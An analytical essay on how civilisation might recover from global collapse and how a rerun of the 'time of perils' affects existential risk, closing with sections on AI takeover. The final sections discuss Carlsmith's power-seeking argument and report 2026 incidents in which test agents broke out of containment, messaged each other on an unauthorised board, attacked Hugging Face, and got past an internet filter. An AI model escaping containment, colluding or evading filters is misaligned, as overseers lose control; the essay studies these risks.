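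Jehn estimates that the next stage, from farming villages to something like medieval England, would take about 2,500 years. He bases this on Wand and Hoyer (2024), who fitted a curve to 23 historical records of how societies in different regions became more complex. Jehn then adds 500 years for industrialisation, because the share of Europeans working on the land began to fall around 1500. About 300 of those 500 years were a slow build-up.

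Jehn intends the total as the time needed under good conditions if every stage succeeds, and he is unsure whether every stage would. He thinks farming peoples would probably get back to a pre-industrial level, because several regions originally reached that level independently. He is much less sure that they would get any further.

Rodriguez and Jehn both start from hunting and gathering, but Rodriguez expects farming to return within years, so her estimate effectively begins at Jehn's second stage. Her unadjusted figure for getting from there to industry is 10,000 years, much longer than his 3,000. Her final estimate is shorter because she divides by as much as 90 to allow for what the old world left behind. Applying her speed-ups to his 3,000 years gives between 33 and 1,100 years. The lower figure is hard to believe for people starting with a few huts and fields, which suggests that her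 most generous assumptions cannot all be true together.

Jehn makes almost no such allowance. He notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years by using technology from countries that had already industrialised, but he sets this example aside because no such countries would exist after a collapse. That is too strict if the survivors have books and machines to study, although manuals are a poor substitute for foreign engineers who can make repairs in person.

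With his figures, the time left depends mostly on how far people have fallen:

| Where rebuilding starts | Time to industrial society on Jehn's figures |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 5,000 years |
| Small farming villages | about 3,000 years |
| Pre-industrial states | about 500 years |
| Pre-industrial economy with industrial countries to copy | about 50 years, judging from China |

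Some readers of Rodriguez's draft assumed a much less severe collapse. One thought rebuilding would take about 200 years, with at most a century to build something like ancient Athens and perhaps another to copy the machines people found, since the slow part of history was inventing things, not making them. Another expected people to have twentieth-century technology within ten years of most collapses, and pointed out that a keen gardener in Chicago lives within a few days' walk of huge cornfields with tractors on them. That may be true the year after a plague, but Rodriguez was describing a world in which everyone who remembered how things worked had died.

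A fall all the way to foraging does not seem the most likely outcome. By her own earlier estimate, one to two billion people are subsistence farmers today. If a plague killed 99.9% of people everywhere, one to two million of the 8 million survivors would already know how to farm without machines. A nuclear winter could interrupt farming for years, but some people would still remember how to farm when the sky cleared. So the most relevant starting point is probably a farming society that can read, and several centuries is a reasonable guess for how long it would take to rebuild industry.

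Population growth makes a much shorter recovery unlikely. A population of 8 million growing by 1% a year would take about 485 years to reach a billion, roughly the number alive around 1800. At 2% a year it would take about 245 years, and at 0.04%, the average rate between 10,000 BC and AD 1700, it would take 12,000. A smaller population could still build steam engines, but making today's computer chips takes a great many specialists and customers. One reader wondered whether people would have enough children. Another replied that families who did would soon make up most of the population, and the first accepted this.

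The readers also disagreed about what Rodriguez meant by recovery. One inferred that she meant roughly the technology of 1945, because she counted only natural dangers during the recovery. Our own civilisation took about 80 more years to reach its present level.

### Farming arose many times, but industry only once

Several peoples invented farming independently after the last ice age, within roughly 5,000 years of each other, so humans seem to develop farming when the climate allows it. Industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there.

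The fact that there was only one industrial revolution is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard it is to industrialise. Rodriguez points out that ideas and goods already travelled around the world by the time it happened, so the first industrial country would have influenced all the others before they could industrialise by themselves. We would therefore expect to see a single industrial revolution whether such revolutions are easy or almost impossible.

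Some historians think other societies came close to industrialising. Rome had growing trade, rising coal production and property rights that encouraged investment. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machines, and its harvests grew faster than its population. Scholars who think a large consumer market was enough for industry blame bad luck for these near misses. Others think industry also required the natural resources of an empire. Under a more demanding theory, it also needed a culture that rewarded invention and Britain's unusual mix of cheap coal and high wages, which gave employers a reason to replace workers with machines. If that theory is right, industry might not return for a very long time.

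MacAskill takes this argument seriously, noting that in 1500 the peoples of the Americas had farmed for thousands of years and were nowhere near industrialising, and that nobody knows whether they would have done so without European conquest. He replies that survivors, unlike these societies, would know that industry is possible and have a good deal of written instruction on how to build it. This seems right for technologies such as the wheelbarrow. As Jehn observes, Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they adopted them. They lacked the idea, which survivors would already have.

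Knowing that a technology is possible isn't always enough to recover it, though. Europeans lived beside Roman concrete buildings for centuries and did not properly recover the technique until 1824. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific once built seagoing canoes, then lost the skill and could no longer leave. Much craft knowledge is passed on through hands-on teaching, and small groups are bad at keeping it because they produce few pupils who surpass their teachers. Henrich gives Tasmania as an example. After rising seas cut it off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually stopped making bone tools and eventually stopped eating fish.

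Books would slow that kind of loss. Rodriguez thinks survivors could learn hygiene, crop rotation and basic physics from them fairly easily, but would struggle with the unwritten parts of medicine and science. Some objects would help more than any book. Craftsmen needed 200 to 300 years of small improvements to make the first precise metal screw thread, but a survivor who finds one in a workshop can use it to cut many more. In the 1980s, an American machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, but he had grown up in an industrial country and did not have to grow his own food while he built it.

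### Whether enough coal is left

Almost every country that industrialised did so by burning coal, and miners took the most accessible coal first. One of Jehn's readers argues that industrialisation could therefore happen only once. Engines and tractors replaced farm workers only because they ran on fossil fuel, and by this reader's figures the modern food system uses about 13 calories of fossil energy for every calorie of food it produces. Without cheap fuel, people would still know how to build engines but couldn't run them.

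The notes to What We Owe The Future give surprisingly encouraging figures for how much easily reached coal remains. As of 2010, coal reserves close enough to the surface for open mining held about 7,800 exajoules, compared with about 7,400 from all the fossil fuel the world burned between 1800 and 1980. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming alone held around 24 exajoules, more than half of the 44 that the notes give for world energy use between 1800 and 1850. That last figure must refer to coal, because wood supplied far more energy than that in those years.

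The world has not run out of surface coal, but people with picks and carts could not reach most of it, because it lies under rock that modern open mines strip away with enormous machines. The early mines were also close to towns and canals. The reserves will shrink if countries go on burning them, and MacAskill is unsure how far demand for coal will fall, so the argument is stronger for a collapse this decade than for one in 2150. Belfield (2023) discusses the question in more detail in a chapter on collapse and recovery.

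If survivors could not get coal, they might use charcoal, which Lewis Dartnell favours in his work on rebuilding civilisation. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and people can keep growing wood to make it. Water and wind could drive machinery and generators. Rodriguez cites researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, and the average American about 90,000. Building a windmill for each European would take a great deal of labour, but a society could reindustrialise long before everyone lived like a modern European.

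Argentina and Brazil offer some evidence that survivors could rebuild industry without relying on coal, since both industrialised mainly with hydropower, oil and gas. But they could buy turbines and machine tools from countries that had industrialised with coal, and nobody has yet built an industrial economy from nothing without it.

Metals are less of a worry because, although the remaining ores are poorer than the ones early miners dug, cities and landfills hold vast amounts of refined steel and copper that people could melt down. Sulphur, which industry needs for sulphuric acid, would be harder to get because miners have taken most of the easy volcanic deposits, but chemists can extract it from pyrite, a common mineral. Rodriguez guessed that the leftovers would outweigh the shortages and speed up a first recovery, though her range of 0.5 to 1.5 times also allows for a slower one. The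 balance would be different after repeated collapses.

Scarce fuel matters mainly because it slows growth. A society that grows slowly can fail to industrialise even if every material it needs exists somewhere.

### How population growth can absorb every gain

The Malthusian trap, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, is the tendency of a poor farming population to grow after each improvement in output until people are no better off than before. Suppose a valley produces 1,000 tonnes of grain a year and each person needs a quarter of a tonne to live. The valley has 4,000 people, the most it can feed. A better plough then raises the harvest to 1,200 tonnes. For a while everyone has 0.3 tonnes, and a few people can stop farming and become smiths or teachers. But better-fed families raise more children. If the population grows by 1% a year, it reaches 4,800 in about 18 years, and everyone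 is back to a quarter of a tonne.

The valley has a better plough and more people, but they are as poor as before. To escape poverty, they must keep increasing the harvest and everything else they produce faster than their population grows. If output grows by 2% a year and the population by 1%, output per person doubles in about 70 years. If output grows by only 0.1% a year, the population catches up every time.

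This is why one reader of Rodriguez's draft thought expensive fuel and minerals might do more than delay recovery. If they kept the economy growing more slowly than the population, the survivors' descendants could stay in the trap. Rodriguez describes a related problem, in which farmers with no surplus can't risk trying a new method because a failed harvest would kill them. Both problems could raise *s*, the chance that recovery never comes.

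The Malthusian trap held for most of recorded history, but humanity escaped it. Larger populations, even poor ones, contain more people who might have useful ideas. Survivors would also start with plenty of land per person. A world of 8 million people growing by 1% a year would take more than four centuries to reach 600 million, roughly the population of 1700. During that time good land would not be scarce overall, and some communities could support schools and workshops.

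The Black Death left each survivor with more land and higher wages, but the economic historian Gregory Clark found that these gains had disappeared within a century. Survivors of a modern collapse might do more with a century than medieval peasants could if they had printed science. According to Rodriguez, one worker farming at the level Britain reached in its agricultural revolution can feed five others, and nothing about such farming is too difficult to relearn. The surplus would be temporary, though, and a society that spent it on palaces and wars could end up back in the Malthusian trap.

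### Farming in a hotter world

If farming needed the stable climate of the past 11,700 years, a worse climate could stop recovery at its first stage. This possibility is the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic. She thinks warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Even a recovery time of 10,000 years is short by comparison, so survivors could not wait for the climate to improve.

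MacAskill is less worried. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he accepts that farming in the tropics would suffer but expects temperate regions to do better and frozen land further north to become usable. His notes cite a 2014 finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that five degrees of local warming had almost no effect on yields in temperate regions. He writes that even with fifteen degrees of warming, North America, Europe and China would stay below the 40 to 50 °C at which the main crops die.

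The figures in his notes also give a rough estimate of the worst case. Each trillion tonnes of carbon warms the world by about 1.65 °C, and other gases add a quarter to that. Burning all the fossil fuel, which he takes to contain three trillion tonnes of carbon, would therefore cause about 6 °C of warming, with a range of 4 to 9 °C. His best guess is that most of that warming would remain after 10,000 years.

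That would be a terrible world for billions of people, but probably not one where nobody could farm. Still, MacAskill was asking whether climate change could destroy a working civilisation, and his answer relied partly on richer countries being able to adapt, which would no longer exist after a collapse. Farmers would have no irrigation pumps, weather forecasts or grain from abroad, and average yields don't show how often a village would face a ruinous run of bad years. I know of no model that tests pre-industrial farming under several degrees of warming, and this remains the least well-studied obstacle.

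The climate would be worst if civilisation burned nearly all its fossil fuels before collapsing, and survivors would then also have little surface coal left for rebuilding industry. A war that ended industry soon would stop most emissions, leaving much of that coal in the ground and a world only moderately warmer than the one in which people first farmed.

### Rome, the Bronze Age and the present

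Historians can study many collapses, but they often use the word for something milder than a worldwide failure of food, water and power. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) gives the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. An empire that breaks into small kingdoms can meet that definition even if most of its people go on farming the same fields.

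The city of Rome had about a million people for the first two centuries AD and did not have so many again until the 1930s. That gap of some 1,700 years is a poor measure of how long civilisation takes to recover, because other places overtook Rome long before it ended. Baghdad became a centre of science while Rome was a small town among ruins, and Song China built blast furnaces. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that Rome's fall helped Europe to industrialise, because no later empire reunited the continent and its rival states had to compete.

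A Happier World's video summary of MacAskill's chapter adds the Bronze Age collapse because the book leaves it out. Around 1200 BC, palaces and states fell across the eastern Mediterranean within a few decades. The Greeks lost the script their palace clerks had used and went without writing for roughly four centuries. They regained writing by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a neighbouring people who had kept theirs.

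Kemp covers several thousand years of societal collapses in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) and argues that many ordinary people lived better once the states that taxed and conscripted them were gone. He expects a modern collapse to be more harmful. A Roman peasant could keep farming without the emperor, but most people today depend on distant suppliers for food, and modern states have nuclear weapons.

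These histories show that people can lose states, cities and even writing and later regain them. We cannot infer from them how likely the world would be to recover from a global collapse, because every one of these societies had neighbours who had not collapsed, and none had to rebuild an industrial economy. The Greeks did regain writing, but it took them four hundred years, even with literate traders sailing past.

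After a global collapse, the region that had fallen least far would be the nearest equivalent to the Phoenicians. If New Zealand kept its power stations, universities and machine shops working while the rest of the world went back to farming by hand, other countries could eventually buy its tools and send their children to study there. China's 50 years would then be a better guide to how long recovery would take than Jehn's 5,000. If every region lost its industry, survivors could learn only from books and ruins.

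## Whether a rebuilt civilisation would be as well placed as ours

MacAskill put the odds of recovering today's technology after a collapse at well over 95%. A society that did so would also regain nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens, and would eventually face AGI. Writers on existential risk use "the time of perils" for the period when a civilisation can destroy itself but can't yet protect itself. We are in it now, and a rebuilt civilisation would have to go through it too. MacAskill has since argued that this second time of perils, or rerun, makes some collapses matter far more to the long-term future than the high odds of recovery suggest.

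### The cost of going through the danger twice

MacAskill starts with a civilisation that has a chance *p* of existential catastrophe on its way through the time of perils. If it gets through, there is a chance *q* that a later disaster will set its technology back by a century or more. (A century back from today is 1926, when people had cars, radio and mains electricity but no electronic computers.) The survivors' descendants recover and go through the danger again, with the same chance *p* of failing. The total risk is the chance of failing the first time plus the chance of succeeding, collapsing and then failing:

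*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*.

For *p*, MacAskill uses Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance, or 17%, of existential catastrophe from all causes this century. For *q*, he supposes 10%. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total from 17% to 18.4%.

This calculation assumes that civilisation always recovers. If 5% of collapses were final, the highest share consistent with MacAskill's odds, the addition would be about 1.8 percentage points. Both figures are small beside the original 17% but large beside the direct risk from some individual causes. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000. If there is a 5% chance that civilisation passes through the danger and is then brought down by nuclear war, and a 10% chance that the rerun ends badly, this adds another 0.5 percentage points, five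 times Ord's figure.

### Collapse before and after the AI transition

These calculations apply only to a collapse that comes after a safe AI transition. The transition is the period in which AI comes to match and exceed human abilities and people settle who or what controls it. If a nuclear war caused a collapse next year, humanity would face the transition centuries from now instead of fairly soon. It has to get through the transition once in either case, so on this measure the war does harm only to the extent that the later attempt is worse than ours would have been.

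If the war instead came ten years after a successful transition, it would bring back all of the main danger, which had already passed. The table shows the difference the timing makes when the first attempt has a 10% risk, assuming that survivors always recover.

| Risk in the rerun | Change in total risk if collapse comes before the transition | Change if it comes after a safe transition |
|---|---|---|
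| 5% | 5 points lower | 5 points higher |
| 10% | none | 10 points higher |
| 20% | 10 points higher | 20 points higher |

The table shows why two people who agree on the likelihood of nuclear war can disagree about how much it threatens the far future. One may expect the war before the transition and the other after it. The top row is not a reason to want an early collapse, because the table leaves out billions of deaths and any chance that recovery fails.

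It is less clear when the first passage ends. In a draft, MacAskill ended it when a civilisation had both aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and reasonably good global governance. A reader objected that such a secure world would be unlikely to collapse. MacAskill agreed that the passage should end earlier, once people have solved alignment even for superintelligence. Another reader pointed out that a setback of a century is an arbitrary threshold too. It matters more whether the disaster destroys every aligned system and the ability to make more, which a setback of ten years might do if it came soon after the breakthrough.

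### What could bring down a world with advanced AI

AI could lead to collapse in some familiar ways, such as by making it easy to design a pathogen well before societies have built defences against one. MacAskill expects even the worst engineered plague to miss some isolated groups, so he thinks collapse is more likely than extinction. Rivalry over AI could also lead states to build far more warheads, which could make a nuclear war worse than it would be today.

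A failed AI takeover is a less obvious route to collapse. Suppose a group of AI systems tries to seize power and people defeat it, perhaps with the help of other AI systems that stay loyal. During the fight, cyberattacks disable essential services, somebody launches nuclear weapons, and most of the electrical grid is destroyed. Humans keep control but can no longer feed themselves. This case doesn't fit MacAskill's model well, because the takeover attempt suggests that alignment was still unsolved. If so, the collapse would have interrupted the first passage, and less would be lost than if the same destruction had happened in a world that was already safe.

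The slowest route begins with a series of frightening accidents that lead to a complete ban on advanced AI. Birth rates keep falling, and over several centuries industries close and their skills disappear. By 2400 a few hundred million people live in simple societies that cannot make advanced chips. Eventually the population grows again and someone develops AGI. MacAskill calls this scenario speculative. It requires birth rates to keep falling and the ban to hold for centuries, but groups that had more children would gradually replace those that had fewer, and any country that broke the ban would gain a large advantage over its neighbours.

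One reader thought that 10% was too high for *q* because AI systems and robots don't catch diseases or depend on farms, and a few of them could hold the expertise of nearly every profession. If robots could run the mines and power stations, a plague might kill most people without stopping industry. The objection is a good one for pandemics, which would have to strike before such robots were common to cause a collapse. It is much weaker for nuclear war or a fight between AI systems, since both would destroy machines as well as people.

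### Civilisations that collapse more than once

A rebuilt civilisation could get through the danger and then collapse a second time. Let *E* be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, however many attempts it gets. After each collapse it is back where it started, with the same chance *E* ahead of it, so

*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *E*, which gives *E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

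With *p* at 17%, the results are as follows.

| Chance of collapse after each success (*q*) | Total risk with one rerun at most | Total risk with unlimited reruns | Average number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 24% | 29% | 1.7 |
| 75% | 28% | 45% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 30% | 67% | 4.0 |

If *q* is 10%, repeated collapse hardly matters, because few civilisations would need a third attempt. If *q* is 90%, humanity reaches lasting safety only about a third of the time, and failure becomes almost certain as *q* approaches 100%. MacAskill also uses the formula to compare two kinds of prevention. When *p* and *q* are both 10%, lowering *p* by one percentage point does ten times as much good as lowering *q* by one point, because *p* applies to every attempt. With *p* still at 10%, lowering *q* does more good only when *q* is above 91%.

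One argument that *q* might be that high comes from Manheim, who suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, civilisation may become so fragile that total collapse is almost certain. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from the neighbours if it lost one. A modern farm may depend on satellites, chip factories and distant servers. If a system needs 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

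A rebuilt society that copied our methods would presumably copy this weakness too. But Manheim makes the hypothesis depend on several assumptions, including that growth never produces enough surplus to pay for ample backups and that some failures remain hard to foresee. Advanced AI might well make both false. His argument is a good reason to doubt that *q* is negligible, but it doesn't come close to showing that *q* is 90%.

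### Whether each attempt would be harder

MacAskill's formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* sets out three models that progressively relax this assumption. They follow a civilisation through several states: a struggle for survival, pre-industrial life, industry, the time of perils, settlements on more than one planet, and settlements around more than one star. A civilisation can also go extinct. The models count only the interstellar state as success and treat it as permanently safe.

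In the simplest, cyclical model, the chance of moving from one state to another stays the same however many civilisations have gone before. If a society in the time of perils, as ours is, collapses and has a 95% chance of getting back to the same point, its prospects from there are the same as before. The collapse therefore reduces its overall chance of success to 95% of what it was. An early collapse is mostly a delay, but a society that already had settlements on several planets would lose much more by falling back.

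In the second, "decay" model, the odds of success worsen with each collapse. Survivors of the first collapse would inherit scrap metal and some fuel, but later civilisations might find no coal worth mining, and by the second or third restart there might be no phosphorus reserves left for fertiliser. If the odds fall quickly, humanity has only a few attempts, however many millions of years remain. It would then make sense to save resources for later civilisations, and a nuclear war that burned cities would be worse than a plague that left them standing. If the odds fall slowly but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, humanity might need hundreds of attempts, and even a mild, long-lasting pollutant could do serious harm by slightly lowering the odds of each attempt.

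The third model tracks progress through the time of perils year by year to include smaller setbacks. In its toy example, a depression delays progress by ten years, during which the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year. This adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of collapse. If a collapse would cut the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.4%.

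These models are useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but not for estimating how bad a collapse would be. They leave nearly all the probabilities blank, omit any change in values after a collapse, and represent AI only coarsely. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that a collapse might be nearly as bad as extinction, but this is explicitly a guess about the result some plausible numbers would give.

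A simpler calculation assumes that the time of perils began in 1945 and lasts 120 years, of which we have survived 80. If scarcer resources made progress *f* times slower for the next civilisation, its time of perils would last 120 × *f* years. With a constant yearly risk *r* of collapse, its chance of getting through would be (1 − *r*)<sup>120*f*</sup>.

| Civilisation | Chance of getting through at 0.1% risk a year | Chance at 0.3% a year |
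|---|---|---|
| Ours, with 40 years left | 96% | 89% |
| The next, at the same speed | 89% | 70% |
| The next, 1.4 times slower | 84% | 60% |
| The next, 4 times slower | 62% | 24% |
| The next, 16 times slower | 15% | 0.3% |

Even at the same speed, the next civilisation does worse, because it has to live through the 80 dangerous years that we have already survived. The more alarming rows depend on *f*, which nobody can estimate with any confidence. They also assume that danger builds up every year. That is reasonable for an accidental nuclear war, which could happen in any year that the missiles exist, but much less so for AI takeover, where most of the danger comes from a single transition. A society that approached that transition 16 times more slowly might have more time to prepare for it.

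### What one success would show about the next

When MacAskill gives the rerun the same risk as the first attempt, he treats the AI transition like a coin toss, which can land differently each time. A reader named Simon pointed out that it might instead be like tossing a coin that has either two heads or two tails, without knowing which. You can't predict the first toss, but once you have seen it you know the result of every later one. If alignment is either easy or impossible for a civilisation like ours, one success would show that it is easy, and a rerun would carry no risk from that source.

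The risk probably depends partly on how hard alignment is and partly on chance in each attempt. Suppose we are 90% confident that alignment is fairly easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each attempt, and 10% confident that it is very hard, with a 91% chance of failure. The risk in the first attempt is then 10%. A success would be strong evidence that alignment is fairly easy, which would lower the risk in a rerun to about 1.9%. With *q* at 10%, the rerun would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the total risk.

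MacAskill accepted that the risk from misaligned AI should therefore be lower in the rerun than in the first attempt. But he replied that if the outcome is fixed in advance, alignment work today can't change it either, so that work should lose some of its value. He also thought that engineered pandemics depend more on chance, which would make them relatively more important. The correction seems only partly right to me, since a first success could depend partly on luck in who happened to run the laboratories and how well the leading states got on. That luck would not carry over to a society that rebuilt a thousand years later.

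### Whether knowledge of alignment would survive

Even if alignment had turned out to be manageable, survivors might have to work it out again, because most of the research exists only as digital files. Consumer solid-state drives may start losing data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep data longer, but their moving parts decay, and after decades of disuse a technician may need a clean room to start them. The computers that could run an old AI system would also be failing as their capacitors dried out and their solder cracked.

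Much of what alignment researchers know is unwritten, including which training methods worked in practice and how to interpret a system's odd behaviour. Hundreds of millions of people can farm by hand, but very few do alignment research, and a collapse that killed 99% of people would probably kill most of these researchers. MacAskill therefore expects survivors to lose nearly all of this knowledge unless someone deliberately preserves it.

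Several of his readers were more hopeful. They thought survivors could keep copying files to newer devices, and if some AI systems still ran for the first couple of decades, those systems could advise people on how to maintain them. This might work in a country that kept its electricity, but not after a collapse of the kind Rodriguez studied, in which people spend centuries without any computers to copy the files to.

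Matt Putz argued that a rebuilt society would put great effort into recovering old knowledge and that, once it was close to building AGI itself, it could probably overcome obstacles such as deciphering old hard drives. Its historians would be curious, and its investors could make fortunes by learning early which technologies had worked. But if a drive has lost its data, no amount of spending will recover it. Investors could also learn from surviving textbooks that large neural networks work, and invest heavily in AI earlier than our investors did.

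The amount of alignment knowledge that survives may matter less than how it compares with surviving knowledge of how to build powerful AI. A society that still knew how to build powerful AI but had lost the knowledge of how to align it would be worse off than one that had lost both. But some current alignment methods, including those that train a model by rewarding good answers, closely resemble the methods that make models capable, so people who rediscovered one might rediscover the other at about the same time. Nobody yet knows whether these alignment methods would still work on superintelligence, so rediscovering them might not be enough.

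Durable archives are the obvious way to preserve knowledge through a collapse. Acid-free paper and microfilm can last for centuries in decent conditions, and people can read them with simple tools. Etched metal also lasts a very long time. The code-hosting company GitHub has stored software in the Arctic on film meant to last 500 to 1,000 years. Experimental storage in quartz glass or DNA may last longer, but a society that had only just rebuilt its first workshops could not read it. MacAskill also suggests keeping people with advanced skills alive in secure refuges, alongside the documents.

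Printing the most important papers and storing them in several places would cost very little, and MacAskill is probably right that it is worth doing. But an archive made now could hold only today's partial results. An archive would be far more valuable after a safe transition, when there would be a complete solution to preserve and the most would be lost in a collapse, as the earlier table shows. The archivists would need to keep adding to it and choose carefully what else to include.

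### Harsher or milder societies

The values of a rebuilt society might matter as much as its technical knowledge, both for how safely it developed AI and for how good its future would be if it succeeded. MacAskill expects those values to be worse than ours, because he thinks the present world is unusually liberal and democratic for its level of technology and a rebuilt one would probably be less so. He admits that people have challenged him on this, that the case isn't very strong, and that someone living in a liberal democracy has obvious reasons to be biased towards it.

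He applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks that society is on course to handle the danger of takeover unusually well, though he calls that a low bar, and so expects the next attempt to be riskier. If the risk of takeover were 5% on the first attempt and 20% on the next, and the chance of a collapse in between were 10%, the second attempt would add about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original risk. But by the same reasoning, anyone who thinks that competing companies and rival states are handling AI unusually badly should expect the next civilisation to do better.

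A disaster could do harm even without a complete collapse. Rose Hadshar thinks catastrophes short of extinction are destabilising and make an existential catastrophe more likely. She suggests that a big war would probably delay AI but could also leave a worse culture in which to develop it. If the war left factories intact but made governments more suspicious and authoritarian, the world might be in more danger than if it had to start again from farming, because it would reach AGI before the hostility had faded.

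Survivors might also learn from the collapse. They would find evidence that an earlier civilisation had built powerful machines and then fallen, and they could design institutions without bargaining with everyone who profited from the old ones. MacAskill doubts that such lessons last, and doesn't think the Spanish flu of 1918 made the world better prepared for Covid-19. One reader replied that the world probably responded better to Covid-19, including by developing effective vaccines very quickly, than it would have with no history of pandemics. Both could be right, since the vaccines depended on a century of accumulated science, and a collapse would destroy that kind of knowledge. Survivors who remembered only vaguely that machines had once ruined the world might be cautious without knowing which machines to avoid.

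The societies that collapse after a safe transition may be slightly freer than average, because a world with many independent powers gives more people the means to start a catastrophic war than a world under one government does. Losing them would then be slightly worse than losing an average society. But if the society that fell was a dictatorship that would otherwise have lasted forever, starting again could give people a better future than the one they lost.

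### Whether aligned AI would prevent a later collapse

If aligned AI made another collapse almost impossible, *q* would be close to zero and the rerun would hardly matter. The EA Forum's *time of perils* entry lists reasons why the danger might fall permanently. Aligned AI could block misaligned AI and many other threats. AI police might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and space settlements would protect humanity from disasters confined to one place.

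MacAskill thinks this could happen eventually but that many people expect it too soon. Several states or companies might control superintelligent systems while still distrusting one another. AI would help them detect new diseases, but it would make biological weapons cheaper and could make crises escalate faster. Space might not offer safety quickly either. MacAskill estimates that energy use could double about 40 times before civilisation needed to expand beyond the solar system, and he thinks those doublings could take decades even if industry grew explosively.

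His value for *q* depends on how long the dangerous interval would last, and he gives little evidence for that. If it lasted 30 years, a 10% chance of collapse would require a yearly risk of about 0.35%, slightly above the higher rate in the table on slower progress. If it lasted five years, the yearly risk would have to be about 2.1%, seven times that rate. So 10% is believable if rival powers remain armed for a generation after the transition, but high if they reach a reliable settlement within a few years.

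A single trusted coalition could shorten the interval by controlling the leading AI system and most of the world's military power. MacAskill considers the lower risk of collapse a modest argument for this arrangement. But a nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its independence might attack first. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) includes preventing collapses among the ways to improve the long-term future, but it also warns that even a democratic country could become autocratic once its rulers no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

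To rule out another collapse, AI would need the power to stop any government from launching its missiles and any laboratory from making a pathogen, whether or not the people in charge agreed. People who later regretted giving it that power would have to take it back from a system built to resist every armed challenge.

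## How people could lose control of their future to AI

People would have chosen to give power to an AI that guarded the world against every weapon. But they could also lose control without making any such choice, by three main routes. These differ in who ends up with the power and in whether the AI systems disobey anyone.

| Route | Who gains power | Do the AI systems disobey? | Would solving alignment prevent it? |
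|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems, against people's will | Yes | Yes, if every developer applied the solution |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps nobody in particular | Not necessarily | Not by itself |
| Seizure of power by a small group | A few people | No | No, and it could make the seizure easier |

A perfectly obedient AI would never take over on its own account, but it would suit a dictator very well.

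### AI systems that take power for themselves

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the fear of AI takeover into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070, developers can afford to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and they model accurately what power over people would allow them to do.
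2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
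6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI that runs a shipping company could move more cargo if it had more money and computers, and if nobody could switch it off. It would have the same reasons to seek these things if its goal were slightly wrong, even if it hated no one. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a capable AI with the wrong goal might work against the people trying to contain it.

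Carlsmith put the chance of all six premises coming true at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He describes the estimate as subjective and highly unstable. It is unstable partly because it is the product of six conditional probabilities, so modest changes to each can have a large combined effect. Raising the average probability of each premise from about 61% to about 68% doubles the total from 5% to 10%.

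The fifth premise is the hardest to assess because seeking power is much easier than getting it. An AI might steal money, break into computers to run more copies of itself, or pay people to work for it. But a chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide, and the defenders would have AI systems of their own. Different AI systems with bad goals might also obstruct one another. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a system that is better than humans can do anything, and he does not think such systems would be sure to win.

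He is also cautious about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Ord and others use. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas people will design and train AI systems. Still, the comparison does show that a takeover needs no single ruler, because chimpanzees are powerless even though no one human controls the world.

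### Warning shots and the escaped agents of 2026

Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways people could still correct. He calls these incidents warning shots, and one of his examples is an AI that breaks out of a contained environment.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that many of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

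The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th. OpenAI says it took until the 20th to find that its agents were probably responsible and move to contain them. It later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI reported that another agent had got past a filter on its internet access during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and announced a wider pause.

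The July attack shows that containment can fail on a large scale and that a developer can take a week to notice. It does not show that the agents were trying to gain lasting power, and nothing suggests the damage was near Carlsmith's trillion dollars. OpenAI could still stop the systems, presumably because they depended on computers it controlled.

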